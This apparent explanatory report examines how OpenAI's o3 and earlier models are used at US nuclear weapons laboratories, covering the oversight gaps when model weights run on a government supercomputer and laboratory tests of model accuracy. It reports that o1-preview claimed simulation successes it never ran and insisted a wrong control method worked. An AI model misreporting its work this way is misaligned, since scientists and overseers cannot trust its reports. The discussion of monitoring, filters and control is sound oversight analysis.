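The public knows more about Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle that carries instruments to measure the conditions a nuclear weapon would meet in flight. The full-size version is 11 feet tall. NNSA (2026) announced it in June and said that Venado and El Capitan, a larger supercomputer at Livermore, had both contributed to the design.

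Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The team connected the AI to its engineering simulation programs. An engineer could ask for a structure that would hold an instrument in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the AI would simulate possible designs, compare the results and present several options. El Capitan calculated the heat flow and vibration. Turner called the AI "OpenAI Version 3". OpenAI has no model with that exact name, but he almost certainly meant o3.

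NNSA wrote that the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing. Aerospace Testing International reported that the project took five months, against about two years by conventional methods, or roughly five times as fast. NNSA's figure of seven may refer to manufacturing alone. 3D printing accounts for part of the gain. Sandia printed the seven pieces of the body at once, nested inside one another, in less than six days. NNSA did not say how much time or money the AI alone saved.

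The flight tests were also modest. In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. The drops could show that the vehicle was stable and its instruments worked, but they could not reproduce the heat of re-entry.

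Brandon Williams, the current head of NNSA, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the project used a commercial frontier model under a licence for government laboratories, with "guardrails" specially configured for national security. He did not name the model, but in the same passage he linked to Vox's article about OpenAI at Los Alamos. If he meant o3, the laboratories' copy behaves differently from the public one. Williams did not say which restrictions had changed.

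### Which of these uses make weapons safer

Stewardship requires the laboratories to ensure both safety, in the narrow sense of preventing accidental explosions, and reliability, which means that a weapon explodes as intended when the president orders its use. A very safe weapon can still be quite unreliable. Engadget's headline about the January agreement used the phrase "nuclear weapon safety", which covers only part of what officials have since described.

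Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, described a possible safety use to Vox. He asked whether AI could help find a high explosive that is "less reactive, so you can drop it, and nothing happens". Warheads contain conventional explosives, and these went off when American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium. Some American warheads already contain less sensitive explosives.

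Lang also raised the possibility of explosives without toxic chemicals, which would protect the people who handle them, and of components that are cheaper and easier to make. He posed these as research questions and did not say that anyone had started work on them.

| Use | Kind of work | Does it make an accidental explosion less likely? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying plutonium ageing | Keeping existing weapons in order | Not mainly; the chief concern is reliability | A stated use of Venado |
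| Less sensitive explosives | Designing new materials | Yes | An idea |
| Less toxic explosives | Designing new materials | No; they protect workers | An idea |
| Cheaper or simpler components | Manufacturing | No | An idea |
| Faster design of test vehicles | Testing existing and future weapons | No | Tried with Aires Tide |
| New types of weapon | Expanding what the arsenal can do | No | A goal of NNSA's leadership |

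A new explosive can also put safety and reliability in conflict. It might prevent an accident, but scientists can learn less from the old nuclear tests about a weapon that contains it. The laboratories would need new experiments and simulations before they could vouch for the changed weapon. AI might reduce that work but not eliminate it.

The work in the last row of the table goes furthest beyond stewardship. Williams wrote that NNSA's leaders want to speed up planned warhead upgrades and to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons not in current plans. He presented Aires Tide as a demonstration of how the laboratories could develop such weapons.

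### Launch decisions are a separate matter

None of these uses gives an AI model any part in deciding to fire a nuclear weapon. The president makes that decision, and the military's command and control system transmits the order to the forces. The laboratories design and assess warheads but do not operate them. Venado is a research computer, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratories have described any connection between it and the launch system.

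Williams drew the same distinction in response to reports that AI models had often used nuclear weapons in simulated war games. Such results matter to anyone thinking of asking a model for advice in a crisis, but they are little evidence of whether one can help an engineer place a sensor.

In the podcast, Keating was more worried about AI that identifies threats or suggests responses to military commanders. He asked how much comfort there is in a human making the final decision if all the information comes from AI. He discussed the laboratories' research separately, as work outside the chain of command.

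### The seven nuclear and security challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 research goals, which it called challenges, for the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up research with AI. Scientific American counted seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. They are goals for the department's AI work as a whole, so they show where it wants AI to help and are not a list of tasks for o3. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes them as follows:

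- **Responding to nuclear threats:** combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports, so that emergency teams can respond in hours instead of days.
- **Using historical data:** turn eight decades of test records, notes, drawings and photographs into files that scientists can search and use in simulations.
- **Running more experiments:** use AI to schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and compare the results with simulations.
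- **Linking design and production:** connect the laboratories that design weapons with the factories that make them, to deliver new weapons faster and at lower cost.
- **Detecting proliferation:** search satellite images and other data for signs that somebody is diverting nuclear material or secretly developing weapons.
- **Speeding up safety reviews:** automate safety analyses and paperwork at hazardous nuclear sites, and cut the time for planning and documents by more than half.
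- **Tracing nuclear material:** analyse recovered material or the debris of an explosion to find out where it came from.

Three of the seven (threat response, proliferation and tracing) are about dangers from other countries or terrorists. The other four concern the American arsenal and the sites that support it. The work on historical data is closest to ordinary stewardship, because it would make the old tests more useful. The work on design and production goes well beyond stewardship, and aims to supply the armed forces with new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost". *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, summarises one of the programme's aims as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". The department's description supports "better" more clearly than "more", since the department promises speed and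 lower costs but sets no target for the number of weapons.

Scientific American's count of seven challenges is reasonable, but other counts are possible. NEI Magazine, which covers the nuclear industry, counted three concerned with weapons development and deterrence. Scientific American left out a challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", which includes AI agents that invent and test ways to purify plutonium and would bring its count to eight.

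In July 2026 the government replaced the list with 33 challenges from more than 15 agencies. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* combines work on experiments with work on design and production, and safety reviews no longer have their own entry. A new challenge covers the design of "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems" and aims to cut development time from years to months. Human experts would supervise the AI and keep responsibility for important technical judgements. This challenge refers to nuclear weapon design more directly than anything in OpenAI's or Los Alamos's January 2025 announcements.

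### Arguments about the risk

Laboratory leaders see AI as the latest in a long line of computers. In 1943 Los Alamos physicists raced IBM punch-card machines against people using desk calculators. The machines won because they did not get tired. The laboratory later used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Bob Webster, its deputy director for weapons, told Vox that people "think we're building Skynet", the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that this was "not what's going on here at all". Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called AI "just more math".

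Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, largely agrees. He told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers", and that nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants it to decide on a nuclear launch. But he also concluded that AI can help with everything in weapons work, since computers can. On this view, AI's similarity to older computers is a reason not to expect a sudden takeover, but it doesn't limit what the laboratories might use AI for.

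Lin also warned that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was especially concerned about judgements about actual or possible attacks. Of the seven challenges, threat response and the tracing of nuclear material carry this risk most directly, because a government might use the results to decide which country to retaliate against. The department wants both systems to report how uncertain their results are, but this helps only if officials under pressure pay attention to the uncertainty.

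The same habit could cause trouble in stewardship, though scientists there usually have more time to check. Grider told Vox that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on" the new tool, but that might only mean it was useful. Calling o3 "just more math" overlooks a difference from the laboratories' older programs. A physicist can inspect the equations in a simulation and trace an error to one of them, but nobody can reliably do this with a language model's weights.

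Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said he had never discussed with colleagues how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, was more concerned about what faster science might produce, such as biological research that could help someone make a weapon. He told Scientific American that the department should spend some of the programme's resources on countermeasures and on protecting its discoveries from hackers.

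Another objection is that faster weapons work may itself be harmful, even if the AI never makes a mistake. If the United States can field new nuclear weapons within months, Russia and China may feel they have to do the same, leaving everyone less time to negotiate limits or reconsider. Williams rejected this objection, writing that the United States is in a "capabilities race" but not an arms race, and that being able to produce new weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons.

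His argument depends on rivals giving up when they see that they cannot get ahead, but they might instead speed up their own work. In its case for the new weapon design challenge, the Department of Energy justifies faster American work by citing "adversaries’ clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development". If Moscow and Beijing reason the same way, faster American work gives them a motive to speed up too. Lang, at Los Alamos, told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI development as an arms race, but he was talking about AI, not the warheads it may help to design. Few formal limits on those warheads remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

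## Who reviews the weapons work and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's one specific promise about oversight of the nuclear work, made in January 2025, was "careful and selective review of use cases" and AI safety consultations from its researchers with security clearances. Neither the company nor the laboratories appear to have published anything since about how this review works on Venado. Most other rules that might apply to Venado have exceptions that probably exclude it.

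### The promise to review use cases

It is unclear from OpenAI's wording who reviews the proposed uses. Its cleared researchers may both review them and advise on safety, or they may only advise while someone else, possibly the laboratories, does the review. "Selective" could mean either that OpenAI would allow only certain uses or that it would review only some of them.

OpenAI also didn't say when the review takes place. Reviewers could have approved a broad category, such as plutonium research, before the model arrived. They could instead look at each project before it starts, or read a sample of conversations afterwards. Reviewers who only approved a category in advance would not find out if a project shifted from maintaining old warheads to designing new ones, but those who read the later conversations might.

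It is also unclear whether a reviewer can refuse anything. A review might come with a veto, but OpenAI did not claim one, and a laboratory can normally ignore advice. OpenAI's staff would also depend on the government for access, because even people with a security clearance can see secret material only if officials agree that their work requires it.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), they apply to current and future partnerships, so they presumably cover Venado. OpenAI promised "a set process" for applying them and expected its decisions to build up into a body of "case law". OpenAI did not say who runs the process, and it planned to share the precedents only within the company.

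The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight, but they do not mention nuclear weapons. Designing a warhead in a lawful government programme would not obviously violate them, so a reviewer could apply the principles strictly and still approve every use that NNSA has described.

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) adds that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government". This is compatible with the 2025 promise, since a supplier can refuse to support a particular use without overseeing its customer. But it means OpenAI expects public bodies to do most of the checking. The company offered those bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its services. It also plans to test tools that would show authorised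 reviewers what officials asked a model and how the answers affected a decision.

### The ban on weapons in OpenAI's usage policies

Until 10 January 2024, the usage policies that OpenAI's customers agree to follow prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI then dropped the general ban on military use but kept the ban on weapons as an example under a broader rule against harming people. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that this applied to any use, "including by the military". OpenAI also told The Washington Times (2024) that its policy barred people from using its tools to "develop weapons", but that some national security uses fit its mission.

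OpenAI's public rules apparently still barred customers from developing weapons when the company agreed to supply three nuclear weapons laboratories. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists one revision in the intervening year, dated 29 January 2025, the day before the announcement. OpenAI described it as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws".

The ban became more explicit after o3 began running on Venado. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from that October, extended it to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ("CBRNE") weapons.

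| In force from | Weapons | Military or national security work | Stated exception for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" | None reported |
| 10 January 2024 | Users must not "develop or use weapons" | General ban removed | None; OpenAI said the weapons ban covered the military |
| 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | Not allowed "without our review and approval" | OpenAI can approve national security uses, but no exception to the weapons ban |
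| 20 November 2026 | Same wording | Same rule, extended to law enforcement | OpenAI "may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to some restrictions |

The 2025 version listed the weapons ban and the national security rule as separate items, so on a plain reading a customer approved for national security work would still have had to obey the weapons ban. The November 2026 version is the first in this sequence with a published exception to the ban. It allows OpenAI to exempt a particular partner for a particular use after considering the safeguards, and gives national security as an example of where OpenAI might do so. The clause does not mention the laboratories or nuclear weapons, and it took effect almost 15 months after the model went into service.

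OpenAI may have had an answer to the conflict before then. Its policies govern the use of OpenAI "services", and a copy of a model on a government computer may not count as one. The unpublished agreement may also contain an exception. Or the company may believe that maintaining existing warheads is not weapons development, though this is harder to argue for Aires Tide, which the head of NNSA presented as a step towards new kinds of weapon.

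Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept in 2024 that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military infrastructure as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. The weapons laboratories have gone beyond that limit. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. Her objection is especially relevant to NNSA, which has a legal duty to design and maintain nuclear weapons, so a test of legality would exclude very little of its work.

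### What changes when the weights leave the company

When OpenAI hosts a model, every question passes through computers that OpenAI or its partners control. Its standard services agreement lets it use customers' content to "enforce the OpenAI Policies, and prevent abuse". The company can keep records, run classifiers (programs that flag or block forbidden requests), suspend a customer, or withdraw the model.

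None of these safeguards runs automatically on Venado, where questions never leave the government's network. Los Alamos controls the machine, so it can decide whether to keep records, who reads them and which filters stay on. OpenAI cannot turn the model off remotely. The model's trained refusals are part of its weights, but the laboratory could retrain the model to remove them.

A contract could give OpenAI back some of this control. For example, it might allow OpenAI employees with security clearances to inspect records at Los Alamos, or require the laboratory to delete the weights if it broke the contract's terms. Even then, OpenAI would learn of a breach only if the laboratory reported it or OpenAI staff found it on site.

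There are good reasons to leave control with the laboratory. An elected government is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and few people would want a private company to be able to interrupt an assessment of the stockpile or hold a record of every secret question. But leaving control with the laboratory also makes the government's own checks more important and OpenAI's promise less reassuring.

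### The Pentagon agreement

OpenAI kept much more control when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified work at the Pentagon. It published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

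OpenAI wrote that the models would run only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of filters and other protections that the company operates. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, and safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI argued that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

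| | OpenAI's online services | Pentagon agreement | Copy on Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Servers of OpenAI or its partners | Cloud servers for classified work | A government supercomputer |
| Who runs the filters | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not public; the laboratory controls the machine |
| Who can monitor use | OpenAI, within its customer agreement | OpenAI, through classifiers and cleared staff | The laboratory; OpenAI's access is not public |
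| Who can stop it | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending the contract | The laboratory; OpenAI's rights are not public |
| Permitted uses | Those allowed by the usage policies | "All lawful purposes", within stated limits | Not public, beyond the promise of review |

By OpenAI's own reasoning, the arrangement on Venado looks weaker than a cloud deployment. The company criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and argued that its own protections were better because it ran the safety software itself in the cloud. It has not claimed to do so at Los Alamos. OpenAI also wrote that it had held back from a classified contract because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", although by then o3 had been running on a classified network for at least six months.

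OpenAI may have been thinking only of military contracts, where the dangers are different. Venado does not fly drones or choose targets, so the red lines would rarely apply there, and copying the Pentagon terms into the Venado agreement would have restricted the weapons laboratories very little. Neither the red lines nor the published contract language limits the use of AI to design a weapon that humans will control. Copying the monitoring would have been more useful, since it would at least have given OpenAI a way to know what it was supporting.

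Outsiders cannot fully check the Pentagon terms either, because OpenAI released only extracts. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that the company could settle questions about the contract only by releasing it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained one of the limits OpenAI had described, on use by intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

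The extracts still did some good, because critics pointed out gaps in them and OpenAI announced additional language on domestic surveillance within days. Outsiders cannot review the Venado agreement in the same way, because OpenAI and the laboratories have not published any of it.

### Government rules and audits

NNSA planned to use AI in weapons design before it had an agreement with OpenAI. NNSA (2024) described a strategy on AI for nuclear deterrence that aimed to make the weapons complex more agile "in designing future warheads". The Department of Energy's general rules on AI came later and don't seem to cover most of this work.

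The main rules are in the Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (29 December 2025). Users must check the facts in a model's output, confirm that it suits the purpose, and take responsibility for it. The department's Chief AI Officer must approve any "high-impact" use, which federal guidance broadly defines as one where AI is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

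The department exempted basic and applied research from this policy. It also exempted AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes computers handling classified information. It left contractors under existing rules. The work on Venado is research on a classified machine at a contractor-run laboratory, so any of these provisions might exclude it from the policy.

Older rules on classification and cybersecurity still apply there. NNSA's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme also looks for attempts to subvert weapons or the systems used to make them. In April, NNSA (2026) described a related strategy for the weapons complex's computers and industrial equipment. These measures might detect a sabotaged model or a stolen password, but they are not designed to assess whether a lawful use of AI is a good idea.

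A board of senior officials coordinates AI across the Department of Energy. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), all board members must be federal employees, so laboratory contractors can advise the board but cannot take part in its decisions. The board has to meet only once a year. The department relies largely on its offices to report their own high-impact uses of AI, and also looks for them with a checklist for new purchases.

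In May 2026, a year after the o3 weights arrived, the Department of Energy (2026) added rules on buying and using AI. The rules implement a White House memorandum on unbiased AI, cover NNSA, and require certain records and contract terms. In December 2025, NNSA was still asking companies, universities and think tanks for ideas about classified computing and "partnership models", ExchangeMonitor (2025) reported.

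Independent auditors do not appear to have published a review of AI in weapons work. The Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, recommended "a comprehensive governance framework" for new technologies such as AI in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). It also found that some sites followed their local federal office on cybersecurity but not the department's chief information officer. Headquarters could have the same trouble enforcing AI rules at the laboratories, though that finding was not about AI.

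The Department of Energy inspector general's earlier audit, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), covered AI in intelligence work. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported on NNSA's scientific facilities in July 2026 and mentioned AI among the technologies that might change NNSA's investment priorities. Congressional committees can question NNSA in closed session and may have done so about Venado, but none appears to have published a review.

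Classification limits what any of these bodies could tell the public. American law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment it exists, and this could apply to o3's answers as well as scientists' notes. The Department of Energy accepts that questions to a model and its answers may be government records that people can request under the Freedom of Information Act. But agencies can withhold classified records, so a request for conversations on Venado would almost certainly fail.

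A request for the agreement with OpenAI would be more likely to succeed, at least for a redacted copy. The Intercept obtained records of OpenAI's Pentagon work by suing for them. Without revealing anything about a weapon, the laboratories could also publish how many uses they have proposed, how many the reviewers have refused and whether OpenAI's staff took part.

### The case made by Tri-Valley CAREs

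The most detailed local criticism comes from Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore and campaigns on nuclear weapons and pollution. The group criticises the Genesis Mission, not the copy of o3 on Venado. But Livermore shares Venado, and the group calculates that nuclear weapons activities make up about 89 per cent of Livermore's requested budget for 2027.

Tri-Valley CAREs is worried first about safety paperwork. Before people work with plutonium, explosives or powerful lasers, somebody has to write down what could go wrong and which precautions to take. An AI tool might miss a hazard, rely on an outdated record or summarise a requirement wrongly, and do so in confident language. The group points out that such a mistake could determine what protective equipment a worker wears or whether a dangerous job goes ahead.

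The group also expects pressure to work faster, since the Department of Energy wants AI to help its sites run more experiments. Software designed mainly for speed could fail to account for things that people in the building know about, such as overdue maintenance, a shortage of trained staff or another team's work next door. More experiments could also mean more hazardous waste. The group fears that officials would treat many small changes as internal matters, although together they affect the surrounding community.

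Its remaining complaint is about the environmental reports, safety analyses and meeting minutes that residents rely on to challenge the laboratory. These records may no longer show how officials reached a decision if part of the reasoning is in classified data, a company's private software or a model's output.

Tri-Valley CAREs warns of a risk but does not cite a case in which AI caused an accident or corrupted a safety document at Livermore. The risk is plausible because faster safety reviews were among the Department of Energy's own goals for the Genesis Mission. Existing regulations provide some protection, since federal officials must approve the safety analysis for a hazardous nuclear facility even if AI drafted it. Those officials may be short of time. The department's Office of Inspector General reported that the department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025,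 but did not say how many of them reviewed safety documents.

In its December 2025 policy, the Department of Energy called human oversight "paramount" and wrote that generative AI should "augment, not replace, human decision-making". The group acknowledges that the department and Livermore accept the need for human oversight and careful validation. It wants them to specify where staff may and may not use AI, have independent experts verify the results, record uncertainty, and decide who is accountable when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong.

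Those details matter because human checks vary in quality. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 safety documents and 20 of them leave out a serious hazard. Reviewers who notice 90 per cent of the omissions let two through. If tighter deadlines reduce that rate to 60 per cent, they let eight through. In both cases the laboratory could truthfully say that a human had approved every document. OpenAI warns in its own principles that human reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or "lack the bandwidth to assess them".

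The laboratories could test their reply by planting known errors in AI-written drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Independent inspectors could also compare documents that staff wrote with AI to ones they wrote without it, not knowing which were which. Rejection rates would be less informative, since a low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely. The results of both tests would not need to include any weapons information, so the laboratories could publish them.

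One possible inspector is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at the weapons sites. The board is beginning to use generative AI too, and on 29 December 2025 it issued a directive on how its staff may do so "without undue risks", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026). If the board and the laboratories come to rely on similar models, a model helping to check a document could miss an error that another model made in drafting it.

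## How well the models handle laboratory scientists' problems

Nobody appears to have published a test of the copy of o3 on Venado. The public evidence comes from other, unclassified work, in which laboratory scientists tried models from OpenAI and its rivals on their own problems. Since 2024 they have reported that the models save a lot of time on programming and algebra but make confident mistakes in physics. Such mistakes were still common in a test that Los Alamos completed in October 2026.

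### Los Alamos tries o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Several Los Alamos researchers were then at a meeting at the University of Michigan, where discussion soon turned to what the model could do. They organised a quick study, and Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) published the results a month later in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*.

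Almost twenty researchers took part, most of them mid-career. Each chose a worthwhile technical problem and had less than a week to work on it with the model. The 16 projects covered subjects as different as power grids, new alloys, protein design and nuclear fusion.

The researchers then rated o1-preview on five-point scales. They judged its solution acceptable or better in 80 per cent of the projects, and strong or better in 40 per cent. Most compared it to a master's or PhD student working as an assistant. They were less impressed by the novelty of its ideas. Their written accounts give a clearer picture of what it could do:

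| Project | What happened | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of random vectors, needed for a proof | Solved at the first attempt; older models managed only some steps, with hints | Some time saved |
| Moving old programs onto GPUs | Correct code within two to three minutes | One program ran 240 times faster; a harder one gained less |
| Solving linear equations on a quantum computer | Correct algebra, which the researcher verified | About an hour's work instead of a day's |
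| The geometry of colour | Correct after the researcher found a sign error | Two days instead of two weeks |
| Forecasting turbulence from a few sensors | Repeated numerical errors | None; slower than an earlier model |
| Steering an unstable system | Wrong, though o1-preview insisted otherwise | Useful only for exploring ideas |

Pruet and colleagues observed that the gains depended strongly on how quickly a researcher could check the answer. In the quantum project, the hour included checking the answer. In the colour project, the researcher went back and forth with the model for a long time before having to work through its derivation by hand to find the wrong sign.

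In a project on nuclear safety, the researcher supplied the key idea. Facilities that handle nuclear material calculate how close an arrangement of the material is to a chain reaction, and set a limit below which they treat it as safe. The researcher wanted a statistical justification for one method of setting that limit. o1-preview did not find one, but some of its equations looked enough like the method's formula for the researcher to guess the connection. The model then proved the guess almost instantly.

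The failure in the control project was more worrying, because o1-preview had probably made up a result. The task was to stabilize a system that sometimes moves in the opposite direction to a push, when nobody knows when this will change. The researcher had solved the problem years earlier as a doctoral student. o1-preview proposed a method and reported that it had worked from all 100 starting points in a simulation, although the model could not run code in ChatGPT at the time. When the researcher ran the model's code, the system went out of control every time. o1-preview attributed this to numerical errors and wrote a new version, which failed in the same way.

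The fusion project produced mistakes that were harder to spot. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. A researcher asked o1-preview and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose the materials and thicknesses of the capsule's layers. The researcher simulated each design and told the model how many neutrons the design had produced, a measure of how much fusion took place. After about ten simulations each, both models' designs had reached roughly 10^16 neutrons, a tenth of the target. The researcher had previously got well over 10^18 with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past results to choose the next design.

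o1-preview explained its choices in the manner of a professional designer, but some of the explanations were backwards. It recommended adding heavier atoms to the outer layer because their X-rays would reduce early heating of the fuel, when in fact extra X-rays would increase it. The researcher warned that such mistakes are "just wrong enough to be able to miss", particularly for someone who knows more about AI than about physics. The researcher still considered the test a success. In their summary of the same project, Pruet and colleagues wrote that frequent errors "limited its overall impact".

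The study's evidence on security was more limited. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o on 23 puzzles from a Department of Energy cybersecurity course, but Pruet and colleagues called these toy problems.

They concluded that "the era of AI assistance for scientific progress is here", and called for a national effort on the scale of the one that built reactors and accelerators at the start of the Cold War. They also acknowledged that the study was not rigorous. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that o1-preview was useful to researchers who could catch its mistakes. Many participants said they worked at least twice as fast with the model, but nobody did the same project without it for comparison.

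### Argonne's larger session

On 1 November 2024 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, held a one-day session with the same model. Researchers brought a scientific problem and worked on it with o1-preview through Argo, the laboratory's own gateway to OpenAI's models. The session produced 180 conversations, and the participants answered five questions modelled on those from Los Alamos. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, reported that:

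- 82 per cent considered such models very important or critical to their team's success
- 59 per cent said the model improved their productivity noticeably or significantly
- 51 per cent compared it to a PhD student or a postdoctoral researcher
- 50 per cent rated its solutions as strong or exceptional
- 21 per cent found its solutions notably novel or groundbreaking

These figures show that many scientists liked the model, but they are weak evidence of how well it worked. The participants were volunteers, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues. They chose their own problems, and some may have picked ones they expected the model to handle well. Nobody timed the same work without the model. A scientist who gets 200 lines of code in a minute will feel faster, but may later lose the time saved looking for a mistake in the code.

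No one independently checked all the solutions. A researcher who did not already know the answer to the Los Alamos control problem could have believed in the 100 successful simulations and given o1-preview the highest rating. Ratings can also be too low, because a day is a short time to learn a new tool. The 82 per cent figure for importance may be partly a forecast rather than a judgement of o1-preview, because the Los Alamos version of that question asked people to take into account the improvements they expected over the next few years, and Argonne may have kept this wording.

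Because the ratings did not show what the model was good or bad at, Cappello and colleagues tried to find out from the conversations. They discarded those with unusable transcripts or easy problems, which left 125 that required PhD-level knowledge. They then had another language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, grade each transcript from 1 to 10 on 29 scientific skills and summarise the results.

In Llama 3.3's evaluation, o1-preview's strengths were knowledge of the subject, clear communication and forming hypotheses, and its weaknesses included judging evidence critically, designing experiments and reasoning about cause and effect. The profile is plausible, but Cappello and colleagues called the exercise a proof of concept that still needed human checking, because language models tend to grade more generously than people do. Llama 3.3 was also generally weaker at science than o1-preview, so it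 could easily have missed subtle errors.

They had more confidence in a slower method, in which two researchers spend five or six hours taking several models through one research problem and grading every step. One such problem came from a prize-winning 2024 paper about saving a copy of an AI model during training, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The paper's key insight was that the weights stay fixed during most of each training step, so the computer can copy them then without pausing. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach this insight, and o1-preview needed one. Older models from Anthropic and Meta invented references when asked for related literature.

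The test also showed how hard it is to tell whether a system worked out an answer or looked it up. Perplexity Pro, a service that searches the web, got top grades on several steps, partly because it had found the paper that contained the solution. Detailed grading can reveal this, but it takes five or six hours per problem, which is too slow for hundreds of conversations.

### The AI Jam

The laboratories held a much bigger trial, the AI Jam, on 28 February 2025. OpenAI counted about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories, who asked more than 4,000 research questions in more than 20,000 prompts. Participants used two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic in its summary, so it is unclear whether its totals include prompts sent to Claude.

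Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) describes one case in the most detail. Russell Bent, an applied mathematician, works on making energy networks run efficiently. He asked a model to summarise the ways researchers describe natural gas pipelines mathematically, and it correctly identified many of them. At his request, it then wrote a program that could go straight into his team's code. Bent had written other versions himself and planned to compare the results, so he was in a good position to judge the program. The laboratory did not publish the comparison.

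Kipton Barros, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, used the models for long mathematical manipulations. He valued them most for bringing together different fields, since no researcher can know all of science. He said that reliability "remains a concern", although the newer reasoning models were improving it. Ben Newton, one of nearly 50 participants from Sandia, tried them on data about the paths of aircraft and ships. He called their performance amazing "in many respects" but did not say where it fell short.

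Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state were more enthusiastic. According to the laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), more than 100 of them tried the models on questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, soil microbes and the power grid. Bob Runkle, a manager who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools, jumped to his feet to show a colleague his results. Nancy Washton, a chemist, said she could do "five times as much" with AI. The laboratory did not say what Runkle asked or how Washton arrived at her figure, so outsiders can learn little about the quality of the answers from either account.

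Better evidence should have been available. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, participants were to collect data on the models' performance across a wide range of realistic tasks. Pacific Northwest promised a follow-up report on the findings. OpenAI's later summary gives only a list of subjects and the numbers of scientists, questions and prompts. It contains no measure of accuracy, such as the share of answers that experts judged correct. The laboratories may have produced a fuller report, but none seems easily available. Grading the answers to even a random 200 of the scientists' more than 4,000 questions would have been more informative than the totals.

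### URSA and the search for a better fusion capsule

In the 2024 fusion test, the researcher passed every simulation result to the model by hand. URSA, the set of AI agents from Los Alamos, does not need a person to do this. Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues tested it on a similar capsule in *URSA* (2025).

One part of URSA proposes a design, criticises it, considers how a competitor would beat it and revises it. An execution agent then runs the design in Helios, a physics program, and reads off the neutron yield. The researchers told the agent ten times to find a design with a higher yield. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to propose designs and o1 to run them, and later repeated the test twice with o4-mini and o3.

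URSA found near-optimal designs in fewer than ten simulations. Starting with 50 randomly spread designs, Bayesian optimisation needed at least 65 simulations to do as well. Starting with 10, it needed 47 in the best of four trials. The difference matters because a detailed fusion simulation can take hours or days on a large supercomputer.

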